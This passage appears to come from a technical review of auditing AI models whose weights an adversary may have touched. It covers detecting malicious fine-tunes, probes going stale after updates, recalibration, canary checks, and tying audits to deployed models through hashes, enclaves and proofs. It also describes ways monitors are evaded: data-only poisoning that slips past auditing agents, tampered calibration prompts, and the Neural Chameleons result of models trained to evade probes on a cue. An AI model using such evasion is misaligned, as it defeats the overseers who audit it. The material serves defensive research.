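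The test set had eight malicious fine-tunes, all built to pass filters that check training examples one at a time, and five harmless ones. The agent audited each one 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of malicious fine-tunes and 100 of harmless ones. With all its tools, it caught 56.2% of the malicious fine-tunes at a false-positive rate of 1%. In their conclusion, Egler and colleagues give a 50% detection rate and say that attackers can still frequently evade the agent.

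The data contributed much of this. At the same 1% false-positive rate, an agent that could only question the two models caught 1.4% of malicious jobs, barely more than chance, while one that could only read the dataset caught 23.1%. The dataset-only agent also had a higher AUROC (0.849) than the agent with every tool (0.811), although the latter caught more than twice as many malicious jobs at the 1% rate. Custody in a fine-tuning service therefore gives the auditor both untampered weights and the examples that shaped them, whereas the clinic has neither.

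What a provider would experience depends on how many of its customers are malicious. If π is the share of malicious jobs, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, then the share of flagged jobs that really are malicious is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a service receives 1,000 jobs and, in round figures, the agent flags 50% of malicious jobs and 1% of harmless ones. If 10 jobs are malicious, the agent flags 5 of them and about 10 of the 990 harmless ones, so about one flag in three is correct and 5 malicious models go into use. If only one job is malicious, the agent has an even chance of catching it and still raises about 10 false alarms, so about one flag in 21 is correct. If 100 jobs are malicious, the agent catches 50 and raises about 10 false alarms, so most flags are correct, but 50 malicious models go into use.

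Reviewing 15 flagged jobs in every 1,000 is not much work. An audit limited to inspecting the dataset and questioning the model cost about $1, while the average fine-tune in the study cost $120. The missed jobs are harder to accept, especially if a rejected customer can come back with a new account and different data. The average detection rate also covers eight kinds of attack, and an attacker would pick the kind that the agent catches least often.

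The 1% false-positive rate is also uncertain, because it comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits of harmless jobs, and those audits covered only five different models. If the true rate at the chosen threshold were 5%, the service in the example would wrongly flag about 50 harmless jobs to catch 5 malicious ones. When no false alarms were allowed, the detection rate of the agent with every tool fell from 56.2% to 6.2%. Ten agents reporting to an eleventh did better, catching 49.4% without any false alarms while using only the dataset and questions to the models. Some of the alarms may be justified, though, since one harmless fine-tune, on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests.

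### When the provider is the suspect

Keeping custody of the weights protects a provider from its customers, but it doesn't help a regulator who suspects the provider, because the possible adversary then holds the weights. The tools described above are also poorly suited to this case, because they look for what fine-tuning has added. Egler and colleagues assume that the model was harmless before it was fine-tuned on the customer's data. Shenoy and colleagues tested behaviours that were already in the base model on which the adapter is trained. For two AuditBench behaviours, the rate of correct reports was 22% and 26% when fine-tuning introduced the behaviour afterwards, and 8% and 10% when it was there from the start. The lower rates are still better than the 0% achieved with plain questions, but a provider that wanted to hide a behaviour would have a better chance if it built it in early.

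Even perfect custody would not help when the provider is honest but mistaken, because nobody has tampered with anything. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised a report that relied on an alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic. One objection was that training a model well and assessing it well may not be independent. If the training had gone wrong, one should expect the assessment to be less reliable than the other evidence suggests. Redwood Research adds that other developers' assessments have the same problems, often worse.

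Defenders of custody can answer that the provider should not be the custodian when it is the one being audited. Someone or something other than the provider would have to control or monitor the copy, such as auditors working inside the laboratory or hardware that attests which weights it has loaded. This keeps the principle intact, but it doesn't help the regulator until such an arrangement exists.

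### When training itself rewards a low score

The argument about equal losses assumed that L depends only on the model's outputs. If a developer adds a probe's score to the loss, L(θ) and L(θ′) may differ, and training favours whichever weights the probe scores lower. This training spoils the probe even though the developer has held the weights throughout.

Here the remedy is to keep the audit tool out of training. The developer can train against one measure and audit with another. AuditBench gives this some support. It trained its models not to confess under questioning, and the introspection adapter, which had no role in that training, still drew at least one correct description from 50 of the 56. But the models were not trained to resist adapters, so the result does not show how an adapter would fare against a model trained on a similar tool. A developer who keeps revising a model until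 it passes the audit is also in effect training on the audit, even if the score never enters the loss.

### What an adversary can do with data alone

A customer who can send only data cannot use the method that defeated the adapter in the clinic's case, or certain other attacks. For example, the full-access backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues requires control of the random numbers used in training, but the provider generates those numbers in a fine-tuning service.

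Still, every malicious model that Egler and colleagues tested came from data alone, and their agent missed almost half of them at a 1% false-positive rate. They expect future attackers to look for datasets that the agent cannot interpret or that distract it. Their own attempts to distract it failed, but they think a sophisticated adversary might succeed. The adversary may also know the tool. Shenoy and colleagues have published their adapters, so a customer who can get the same base model can test an attack privately. This risk is smaller for a provider whose base model is secret.

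Custody of the weights gives the provider several ways to respond. It can repeat an audit cheaply, combine an agent that reads the data with an adapter that reads the weights, and train again with different settings if the results are unclear. It can also use the customer's data to build a new tool for each fine-tune. Kutsyk and Zieliński did this and raised the average hit rate from 0.39 to 0.66, though 29% of all answers still described behaviours the model did not have. Because the model stays on the provider's machines, the provider can also keep checking requests and answers after release, which Egler and colleagues left for future work. No one has yet measured how many malicious jobs would get past all these checks together.

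## The answer that the auditor can recalibrate on the model received

An auditor who can't control who held the weights can still choose when to calibrate the tool. The clinic that bought a model from EvilCorp has the finished file on its own machines, so it can recalibrate the tool on that file. If the tool failed only because it was calibrated on an older copy, this should fix it. Nearly all the evidence on how well recalibration works comes from updates that weren't intended as attacks.

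### What ordinary updates do to a frozen probe

Duan's measurements are the broadest. They cover two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and linear probes for four tasks: detecting harmful requests, detecting high-stakes situations, detecting personal data, and telling dangerous prompts from safe ones that only sound dangerous. The probes stayed frozen while the models went through twelve kinds of update. In total, the measurements cover 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and training run.

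Quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer digits, did little harm to the probes. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, depending on the method. After fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, it fell by that much in 43% to 54% of cases, and about one probe in seven ended up with an AUROC below 0.70. None of the 840 quantised cases fell that low. Merging the adapter into the weights instead of keeping it separate made practically no difference. QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a quantised model, did the most damage.

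How much a probe degraded depended as much on its task as on the update. Probes for personal data lost at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, while those for prompts that sound dangerous did so in only 8%. The personal-data probes degraded most after privacy training, but training a model on refusals left the probes for dangerous-sounding prompts fairly stable. The stated purpose of an update is therefore a poor guide to which probes it has damaged. Duan also trained a program to predict the large drops from facts known before anyone tests the updated model. It ranked the risky cases better than simple averages of past results did, but it learned from accidental drops, and there is no reason to expect it to work on an update that someone designed to mislead the auditor.

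Duan suggests that probes still work after quantisation because it is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, while fine-tuning can rearrange the model's internals. That can't be the whole explanation, since Merrill and Medley's changes also preserved the outputs and still defeated their tool. A simpler explanation is that quantisation keeps every weight close to its old value.

The most encouraging result for recalibration is that the information a probe relies on usually survives fine-tuning, even when fine-tuning moves it within the activations. In 42 cases, Duan fitted new probes on the updated activations, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

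The most straightforward way to recalibrate is to fit a new probe, and how much work that takes depends on what the labels describe. If they describe prompts, as "harmful request" does, an auditor who kept the labelled prompts can run them through the new model and refit the probe immediately. A label like "deceptive answer" describes what a particular model said, so somebody has to collect and label the new model's answers first, a step that less laborious repairs try to avoid.

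### Translating the new activations into the old ones

Realignment keeps the old probe and translates the new model's activations for it. The auditor runs the same prompts, which need no labels, through the calibration copy and the updated copy. Each prompt x then gives a pair of activation lists, h(x) from the old copy and h′(x) from the new one. The auditor looks for the matrix A that makes

Σ |h(x) − A h′(x)|²

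as small as possible, where the sum runs over all the prompts. From then on, the probe reads A h′(x) in place of h′(x), with its coefficients and threshold unchanged.

The probe from the earlier toy example had w = (2, −1), b = −1 and T = 1, and a harmful prompt with activations (1.5, 0.5) scored 1.5. Suppose an update halves the first activation and doubles the second. The same prompt now has activations (0.75, 1.0) and scores −0.5, which is below T, so the probe misses it. Running a few harmless prompts through both the original and updated models is enough to fit a map from the new activations to the old ones. The map doubles the first activation and halves the second, which restores (1.5, 0.5) and the score of 1.5.

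Fitting A for a real model takes more data than that. With 4,096 activations at a layer, A has almost 17 million entries. Each pair of lists supplies 4,096 equations, so determining A completely takes at least 4,096 pairs. With fewer pairs, the result depends partly on assumptions built into the fitting method. Ridge regression penalizes large entries, while the orthogonal Procrustes method allows only rotations and reflections.

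Duan tested realignment on 216 cases. The frozen probe was still good enough in 105 of them, and realignment repaired the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but recovery was often close to complete. The best realigned probes for personal data reached an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. When Duan deliberately paired the old activations for one prompt with the new activations for another, the fitted map made the probes much worse. The repair therefore depends on a real correspondence between the two copies.

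This is the practical counterpart of the theorem about equal outputs, since the auditor estimates the theorem's matrix A from examples. But fine-tuning changes the outputs, so there may be no single matrix that fits every input. A matrix fitted on everyday prompts may be wrong for exactly the inputs on which the new copy has learned to behave differently.

### Measuring by angles instead of coordinates

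Another way round the problem is to build a probe that depends less on coordinates in the first place. Bakker and Louizos choose a fixed set of example texts, called anchors, and describe every new text by how close its activations are to those of each anchor. With anchors a₁ to aₖ, the description of a text x is the list

r(x) = (angle between h(x) and h(a₁), …, angle between h(x) and h(aₖ))

where the angle between two lists u and v is arccos(u · v / (|u||v|)). The probe reads these k angles, usually 300 or 600 of them, and never sees the activations themselves. In the main version, h(x) joins the activations of all layers into one long list, so nobody has to decide which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another.

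Anchored probes can also be transferred to a different model. Although Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have activation lists of the same length, ordinary probes moved between them did no better than chance in the main tests. Anchored probes transferred well, keeping at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC when averaged over each type of task. An auditor could therefore calibrate on a model that the suspected adversary has never touched, and would only need to run the anchors through the suspect model.

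A transferred probe that detects nothing may have failed to transfer, and the auditor can't tell without some labelled answers from the model under audit. A probe for whether a mathematical solution will turn out correct scored 0.524, close to guessing, when Bakker and Louizos moved it to GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on that model's own activations scored 0.787, so the information was there and the transferred probe missed it.

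Anchored probes also held up better after an update to the same model. When Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on refusals, ordinary probes lost 0.048 to 0.098 of AUROC, while anchored probes that used six layers at once lost 0.001 to 0.042. Angles alone don't explain the difference, because anchored probes limited to one layer did worse than ordinary ones on the larger model, losing up to 0.130.

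Geometry is another reason for caution. If an update only rotates the activations, and the auditor runs the anchors through the updated model, every angle stays the same, but stretching changes the angles. For example, the lists (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45° apart, but doubling the first entry of each gives (2, 0) and (2, 1), which are about 27° apart. The matrix in the theorem about equal outputs can stretch as well as rotate, so using angles doesn't generally protect against someone who can choose the matrix. In the tests on updates, Bakker and Louizos mostly kept the anchors' old activations, and running the anchors through the updated model brought no consistent gain, so the robustness they measured didn't come from rotations cancelling out.

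### When the ranking survives but the threshold does not

These results are all in AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied how model updates affect a probe whose threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They used 16 updates published by developers, such as from a base model to a version that follows instructions, or from one version number to the next. They tested two of the updates on two datasets and the rest on one, for a total of 18 cases.

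In ten of the 18 cases, the false-positive rate at the old threshold at least doubled. In one it fell to less than half its original value, and in the other seven it stayed between half and double. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when Mistral-7B went from its base version to its instruction-following one. The AUROC in that case fell by 0.0058, from 0.9170 to 0.9112, and it changed by no more than that in any other case. None of the 18 probes was stale by Duan's criteria.

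A short calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution. A threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.326 standard deviations above their mean. If an update raises every score by d standard deviations, the new false-positive rate is

1 − Φ(2.326 − d)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. The AUROC stays the same if the harmful scores rise by the same amount. For a threshold set at 5%, the number 1.645 takes the place of 2.326.

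| Shift of all scores, in standard deviations | False-positive rate, threshold set at 1% | False-positive rate, threshold set at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 12.6% |
| +1.3 | 15.2% | 36.5% |

A shift of 1.3 standard deviations is thus enough to produce a rise like the one in Mistral-7B. The same shift multiplies a 1% false alarm rate by about 15 and a 5% rate by about 7, so thresholds are least reliable for the auditors who most need to avoid false alarms. Even if the mean stays the same, a one-fifth increase in the standard deviation raises the 1% rate to 2.6%.

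Shire and Kim checked whether real updates behave like this. They recorded their predictions before scoring a second set of nine updates, with the probe read at several layers. From the changes in the mean and spread of the harmless scores, they could estimate the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73% using the change in the mean alone. Both percentages were lower among the cases where the rate had changed noticeably.

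In all ten cases where the false-positive rate rose, the probe also caught more harmful prompts, because every score had drifted towards the harmful side. On Mistral-7B, the share it caught rose from 40% to 79%. But an auditor who counted flags would judge the new model far more suspicious than the old one without good reason. At a nearby layer, the probe flagged 48% of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, up from 5%.

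The one case in the opposite direction is more worrying. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of the instruction-following Mistral-7B, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. Nobody had tried to hide anything from the probe. One such case in 18 is too few to show how common this is, and all the models were small, with at most nine billion weights. The two halves of the study also prompted the models differently, so the kind of update may not be why there were more failures among the base models.

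Safety updates can disturb a threshold more than other updates do. In a separate test, Shire and Kim fine-tuned one model on safety data and on general instructions for the same number of steps. One safety dataset, which shared no items with the test prompts, moved the false-positive rate about 5.5 times as far from its target as the general instructions did. They did each training run only once.

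### Noticing the change and correcting for it

The auditor can use a store of harmless prompts, with their scores on the calibration copy, to notice that a threshold no longer gives its target rate, without needing labelled prompts. For their estimated-rate check, Shire and Kim run these prompts through the new model and use the mean and standard deviation of the new scores to calculate, from the normal distribution, what fraction should now lie above T. If the mean has risen by 0.4 old standard deviations and the standard deviation has risen by a tenth, the expected rate is 1 − Φ((2.326 − 0.4)/1.1), or about 4%. That is four times the target, and the check raises an alarm whenever the rate has at least doubled or halved.

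The comparison covered this check and three others across 156 combinations of update and layer. The AUROC rule raises an alarm if AUROC has fallen by at least 0.05 or is now below 0.70. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a standard test of whether two sets of numbers come from the same distribution.

| Check | Stored prompts it uses | Share of slipped thresholds it flagged | Share of sound thresholds it cleared |
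|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | harmless and harmful, labelled | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate | harmless | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of flags | harmless | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | harmless | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule is the only one of these that needs harmful examples, and it missed almost all of the unsound thresholds. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test caught the most but also raised an alarm for nearly half of the sound thresholds, because it reacts to changes anywhere in the scores, not only near T. Counting flags on the stored prompts did about as well as the estimate.

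To recalibrate, the auditor scores the stored prompts on the new model and chooses a new threshold T that 1% of them reach. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98% and 1.02% in all nine cases where Shire and Kim tried it. Recalibrating corrects the false-positive rate, but the share of harmful prompts caught at that rate depends on the new model. The auditor caught 40% of harmful prompts before the Mistral-7B update, 79% after it with the old threshold, and 35% after it with the new one.

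Realignment did not fix the threshold. Shire and Kim fitted both kinds of map to three groups of nine updates. The false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 with ridge regression and in 13 with the Procrustes method. Duan's finding that no realigned probe needed further calibration holds for AUROC, the measure Duan used to judge the repairs. An auditor who realigns a probe still has to count its false alarms afterwards and, if necessary, set a new T.

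The stored prompts must resemble those originally used to set the threshold. Live traffic is a risky substitute because its make-up changes, though it is easy to collect. In one repair that used traffic, an increase in harmful requests from 1% to 5% between the two measurements reduced detection to between 21% and 32%, because the method treated the effect of the extra harmful prompts as drift in the scores.

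### When somebody wants the recalibration to fail

An adversary, unlike an ordinary update, can respond to the auditor's repairs. Shire and Kim report that an attacker who controlled the update lowered detection for one of three targeted categories of harm, in three of five training runs, without setting off either the AUROC rule or the estimated-rate check. Both checks can miss such an attack because the estimated-rate check uses only harmless prompts, which can't reveal missed harmful ones, and the AUROC rule averages over all categories.

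The auditor can fill that gap with canaries, which here are harmful prompts with known labels, grouped by category, that only the auditor holds. The auditor measures what share of each category the probe catches on the calibration copy, measures it again on the new model, and raises an alarm if the share for any category has dropped too far. Shire and Kim used 47 to 99 canaries per category. The check flagged all three attacks that had previously gone undetected and gave no false alarms in 603 trials on clean updates, but they had chosen its alarm level on those same trials.

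The evidence for canaries is weaker than it looks from these numbers, because Shire and Kim designed the check after seeing the results of the attack, and no attacker tried to evade it. With 50 canaries in a group, a loss of ten percentage points is only five prompts, so a careful adversary might aim for a smaller loss. Canaries also protect only the categories they cover, and only while they stay secret. An auditor who worries about ten kinds of harm needs ten sets, and has to replace any set that leaks.

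An attacker can also tamper with the stored harmless prompts. When an attacker controlled 1% of them, the probe with the re-set threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. This was worse than leaving the probe frozen, since the frozen probe still worked to some extent. The same tampering affected realignment much less, changing its false-positive rate by a factor of two or more in only 5 of 162 cases. The auditor can defend against this by keeping the prompt file where nobody else can write to it, which is far easier than guarding a model that several firms have to handle.

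A more basic objection is that recalibration can fail even when every stored prompt is sound. *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can learn to evade monitors that someone fits after its training is finished, if a certain cue appears in the prompt. The method worked on models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with little effect on their scores in standard tests. Non-linear probes and groups of probes at up to eight layers were harder to evade, but the models could still evade them to some extent.

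In this case, the auditor has calibrated the probe on the exact copy being audited, after the last change to it. The new probe works on every prompt without the cue, so tests of its accuracy don't reveal the problem. A one-off audit goes wrong only if the auditor's own prompts contain the cue, but a probe that screens live requests can fail whenever a user includes it. McGuinness and colleagues trained these models deliberately to find out whether the skill can be learned at all. Their result shows that an adversary who controls the training could teach a model the skill, but it is not evidence that models pick it up by themselves.

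Recalibrating on the model received therefore stops an adversary who has held the weights from benefiting from a tool fitted to a different model. But the adversary can still build a model that behaves one way while the auditor is fitting the tool and another way later. The backdoor theorems allow for this in principle, and *Neural Chameleons* shows it in working language models.

### What the auditor has to be able to trust

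With each repair, the auditor no longer has to trust the model's history, but must trust something smaller instead. Realignment requires the chosen prompts and either the calibration copy or its stored activations for those prompts. Resetting a threshold requires harmless prompts from the right population. An anchored probe requires its anchors, and the version that did best after updates also requires their original activations. Fitting a new probe requires labelled examples of both kinds, but no older copy of the model. Canaries must be correctly labelled and kept secret.

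The clinic could assemble most of this. It can download the public base model from its original developer rather than from EvilCorp, and it can write its own prompts and keep them on its own machines. It must also run EvilCorp's model with its own software to compute the activations. Otherwise, it would be recalibrating on whatever numbers EvilCorp chose to send. Recalibration is therefore much more useful to a buyer who receives the weights than to a customer who can only send questions to somebody else's server.

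Realignment can restore a probe that the clinic already has, but the clinic probably has none worth restoring. Fitting a probe for the behaviour it fears requires examples of a model nudging patients towards EvilCorp's drugs and of the same model not doing so. Public datasets of harmful requests are plentiful, and most of the staleness measurements use them, but they are of little help with a behaviour that one supplier invented and nobody has described.

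The new calibration is valid only for the model file the auditor used. A probe that screens live requests therefore needs recalibrating after every model update, although resetting a threshold only requires running 1,000 prompts through the new model once.

### Would it have worked against a deliberate rearrangement?

Nobody seems to have tested realignment against the kind of change that Merrill and Medley made. Their own auditor had no chance to recalibrate. Duan tested realignment only on ordinary updates, as did Bakker and Louizos. Shire and Kim attacked their own probes, but they did not rearrange a model's internals while keeping its outputs the same, and they did not try realignment on the models they attacked.

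The theorem about equal outputs implies that the auditor can recalibrate a linear probe on the last layer, because enough pairs of activations determine the matrix that relates them, and realignment finds that matrix. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for other layers or for outputs that are only nearly equal.

Merrill and Medley attacked an introspection adapter, not a probe. An introspection adapter is an addition to the model's weights, so translating activations does not repair it, and the auditor would have to translate or retrain the adapter itself. Retraining an adapter has a drawback that retraining a probe doesn't, because the auditor would have to repeat the whole training procedure with the received model as the base. EvilCorp's hidden behaviour would already be in that base, and Shenoy and colleagues found their adapters much worse at reporting such behaviours. The retrained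 adapter would fit the received model but might still miss the one behaviour the clinic cares about.

Cha and colleagues ran the nearest experiment, on small networks that store pictures. Besides normalising the weights, they tried training a reader in advance on many rewritten versions of the networks. After a rewrite, the reader's accuracy on simple shapes fell from 100% to 95.0% with this training, compared with a fall from 96.7% to 20.0% without it. The training protected less well on handwritten digits, where accuracy fell from 66.0% to 55.5%. On photographs, a reader corrected for one kind of rewriting remained sensitive to another kind until they corrected for that as well.

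This answer would not be hard to test directly. Researchers could take Merrill and Medley's seven altered models, give the auditor the untouched base model and a private set of prompts, and let the auditor translate the adapter before using it. If detection returned to its old level, the structural disadvantage in that experiment would have resulted from a missing calibration step. If it did not, the clinic would have good reason to insist on doing the fine-tuning itself.

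## The answer that the audited model can be tied to the model in use

Recalibration can at best give the auditor a correct verdict on one file. The clinic also needs to know that the same file will be used to question its patients next month, and if EvilCorp hosts the model instead of delivering it, the clinic never has the file. The fourth answer is to make later changes detectable. Someone records the model's identity at the time of the audit, and the provider later has to show that its answers come from the same model. The least demanding method takes minutes with standard software, while the most demanding would take weeks of computation for one long reply from a large language model.

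### A signed hash of the file

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short value, which is 32 bytes long for the common function SHA-256. Changing a single bit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. The auditor hashes the weights file, puts the hash in the audit report and signs the report with a private key. Before the insurer's engineers load a model, they check the signature, hash their own file and compare the result with the hash in the report. The only significant overhead is reading the file once.

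If the hashes match, the engineers can conclude that the files are identical, provided they trust the hash function, the auditor's protection of the key and the machine that does the comparison. Publishing the hash also serves as a commitment. The provider can't later claim that the audit concerned some other file, and the hash does not reveal the weights.

A model's hash changes if engineers merge an adapter or compress the weights after the audit, just as it would after an attack. The simplest way to avoid this is to audit the packaged file that will run; otherwise, someone has to vouch for the conversion from the audited model to that file.

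A hash gives much less protection to a customer who uses the model over the internet. EvilCorp could publish the hash of the audited file but run a different file, and the clinic would have no file to check against the hash.

### Hardware that attests what it has loaded

Some processors can set up an enclave, a part of the machine whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. The processor can hash the software in the enclave and sign the result with a key that nobody can extract. A remote user who checks this signature learns what the enclave is running without trusting the server's operator.

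Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to connect an audit to later use:

1. If the model needs compressing, the provider does this inside an enclave. The attestation links the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version, which deals with the packaging problem.
2. For the audit, the provider sends encrypted weights to a fresh enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and data. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, code and data to the result. The statement goes into a public log.
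3. For use, the provider loads the model into an enclave that compares its hash with the log and stops if they differ. Each user gets an answer with a signed statement that covers the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

The auditor never sees the weights and the provider never sees the test questions, so neither has to trust the other with a secret. Users learn that their answers came from the audited model. The check also catches accidental errors, such as an engineer deploying the wrong version.

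Everyone has to trust the maker of the hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon, the company that also ran the cloud. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves, including side channels, which leak secrets through signals such as timing. The parties can repeat the audit on hardware from several makers and let each user decide which to trust, but then a single broken enclave can expose the weights or the test questions.

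The prototype ran a compressed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary processors at 1.84 tokens (words or word fragments) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. Running without a graphics processor multiplied the cost by 21.7, and the enclave multiplied it by 2.2. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with built-in enclaves to reduce the overall overhead to as little as five times, but they note that such processors could not yet be combined to hold a model too large for one.

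### Committing first and checking a sample afterwards

In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid the size limit by having the enclave check only pieces of the computation. Their system, AFTune, protects customers who send training data to a provider and never see the weights. The provider might skip half the training, substitute a cheaper model or plant a backdoor. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent addresses the opposite risk, protecting a provider from such customers.

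1. Before there is any contract, the provider publishes a hash of its base model. The customer hashes the training data.
2. The two sides divide the training run into a grid, with the model's layers along one axis and the training steps along the other. One block of the grid might cover four layers and eight steps.
3. The provider trains the model on its usual machines. It stores the numbers that pass from one block to the next and sends the customer their hashes.
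4. Once all the hashes have arrived, the customer chooses which blocks to check.
5. An enclave at the provider loads each chosen block and checks the stored numbers against the hashes. It then repeats the block's calculations and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences.

The hashes are useful even though the suspect computed them, because each block's output is the next block's input. Suppose the provider computes the first two blocks honestly and falsifies the output of the third. Repeating the third block's calculation on its recorded input would then give a different output. The provider could falsify that input too, but it is also the second block's output, so the mismatch would move to the second block. If the provider keeps falsifying earlier records to hide the mismatch, they eventually conflict with the published hash of the base model or with the customer's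 own data. At least one block must therefore fail if checked.

Checking a sample of blocks is enough because the provider has to commit to the hashes of every block in step 3, before the customer chooses which blocks to check in step 4. A provider that knew the choice in advance could compute those blocks honestly and falsify the rest, and the customer would catch it only by checking the whole grid. Jin and colleagues recommend that the customer wait until training has finished before checking any blocks. If the customer starts earlier, the provider can watch when the enclave is active and may learn which kinds of block the customer tends to choose.

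If the provider has corrupted a share s of the blocks and the customer makes k random checks, each check misses with probability 1 − s. The chance of catching at least one corrupted block is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

| Share of blocks corrupted | 10 checks | 50 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.1% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% | 95.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 25.9% |

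The chances are slightly better if the customer never checks the same block twice. To be 95% sure of catching the provider, a customer needs 29 checks if 10% of the blocks are corrupt and 299 if 1% are. These numbers hardly depend on the length of the training run, so sampling is a good way to detect widespread cheating even in a very large job.

Checking a random sample of blocks is much worse at finding small changes than large ones. Jin and colleagues calculate that, for Llama-3.1-8B, checking 5% of the blocks catches a provider that skips half the training steps 99.3% of the time. If the provider instead alters a tenth of the weights at a single step, checking half of all the blocks catches it only 50% of the time. A frozen audit tool is most at risk from one targeted rewrite of the weights, which may touch very few blocks, so a customer who wants certainty has to check every block. Short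 of that, the customer can improve the odds by checking where a particular attack has to leave traces. Poisoned data, for instance, has to enter through the first layers. If a tenth of the examples are poisoned, checking 20% of all blocks at random catches this 35.9% of the time, while checking half as many blocks, all of them input blocks, catches it 97.8% of the time.

Recording the hashes and border values added 18% to 36% to the training time of Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the size of the blocks. With blocks of four layers and eight steps, training on 2,048 examples took 76 seconds instead of 63 and produced 146 gigabytes of records. Checking one such block took the enclave 48 seconds, so 29 checks would take about 23 minutes, far longer than the training. But the customer can divide the checks among several enclaves, and the checks don't use the provider's graphics processors.

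AFTune also treats each answer from the finished model as a single step that the customer can check later. For the two language models tested, this made answers 4% to 15% slower, and each check took 6 to 27 seconds. Checking answers requires more exact arithmetic than checking training. In the 16-bit format that Jin and colleagues tested, tampering no larger than ordinary rounding differences can change an answer, so they set 32-bit numbers as the minimum.

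The customer still has to trust the enclave and the published base model. Jin and colleagues argue that a provider cannot tailor the base model to attack a particular customer if it publishes the model's hash before any contract. This is true, but the provider could still put behaviour that works against all its customers into the base model before publishing the hash, and every check would pass.

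### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check that a computation on secret data was done correctly without seeing the data. An AI provider can keep its model's weights secret, publish their hash, and supply an answer with a proof that it came from weights with that hash. Forging a proof would require solving a mathematical problem believed to be infeasible. The verifier doesn't have to trust a chip maker. Some versions need a public setup ceremony, which is safe as long as at least one participant destroyed the random numbers they contributed.

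South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) apply this to test results in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The provider runs the model on a test set and publishes a proof for each answer, or one combined proof of the final score. Anyone can then verify that a model with a particular hash achieved that score. They also describe a "Volkswagen scenario", in which a provider fine-tunes a model for safety, making it perform somewhat worse, then reports the safety results but serves the original model. To guard against this, a user can challenge any answer, and the provider has to prove that the answer came from weights with the same hash as the tested model.

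Since proofs are slow, South and colleagues suggest that the provider answer immediately and prove the answer later, only if challenged. This weakens the guarantee, because a late proof shows that the provider has the audited model and that this model would give the same answer, not that it did. A cheaper substitute therefore passes whenever its answer matches the audited model's. The formula for random checks still applies to k random challenges, but s is now the share of answers on which the two models differ. If the substitute treats only one claimant in a thousand differently, random challenges will seldom detect it. A claimant who challenges a suspicious decision is much more likely to do so.

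*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a system in which the provider also proves how it trained the model. The provider commits to its dataset, takes the order of the examples from a public source of random numbers, and publishes proofs that training on this data produced the committed weights. A user can then propose any function of the data and weights, such as a search for copyrighted pictures. If the provider agrees, it computes the function and proves the result. The user learns the result and the model's architecture but nothing else about the weights or data.

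A proof of training addresses the problem Merrill and Medley raised. If EvilCorp had to prove that its weights came from the public base model through ordinary training on a committed dataset, it couldn't rearrange them afterwards, because the proof would no longer match the file. The clinic would have much of the protection that a fine-tuning service has, without running the training itself. But Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested only image classifiers and a small recommender system, and they say ZkAudit does not protect against poisoned data.

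Their audits were affordable at that scale. Checking whether the recommender unfairly ranks a film lower cost $0.42 or $10.59, depending on the precision, and a copyright check of about a thousand flower pictures cost $108. Measuring how the recommendations would change with different inputs required proving the training twice and cost $8,456. Checking one proof takes about 10 milliseconds, but proving a single training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, still describes proofs of training as substantially harder than proofs of answers, because training is long, often involves randomness and is orders of magnitude more complex.

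Even proofs of answers are far too slow for everyday use of language models. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds to prove one step of a toy language model with 250,000 weights. Specialised systems have since handled models thousands of times larger. A test in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that a system called zkLLM took 388 seconds for one pass through Llama-2-7B and 2.36 seconds to verify the proof. For the 13-billion-weight version, *DiFR* (2025) reports 986 seconds to commit and 803 seconds to prove. A language model normally makes one pass for each token it produces, so on those figures a reply of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days for the commitments and more than 18 for the proofs.

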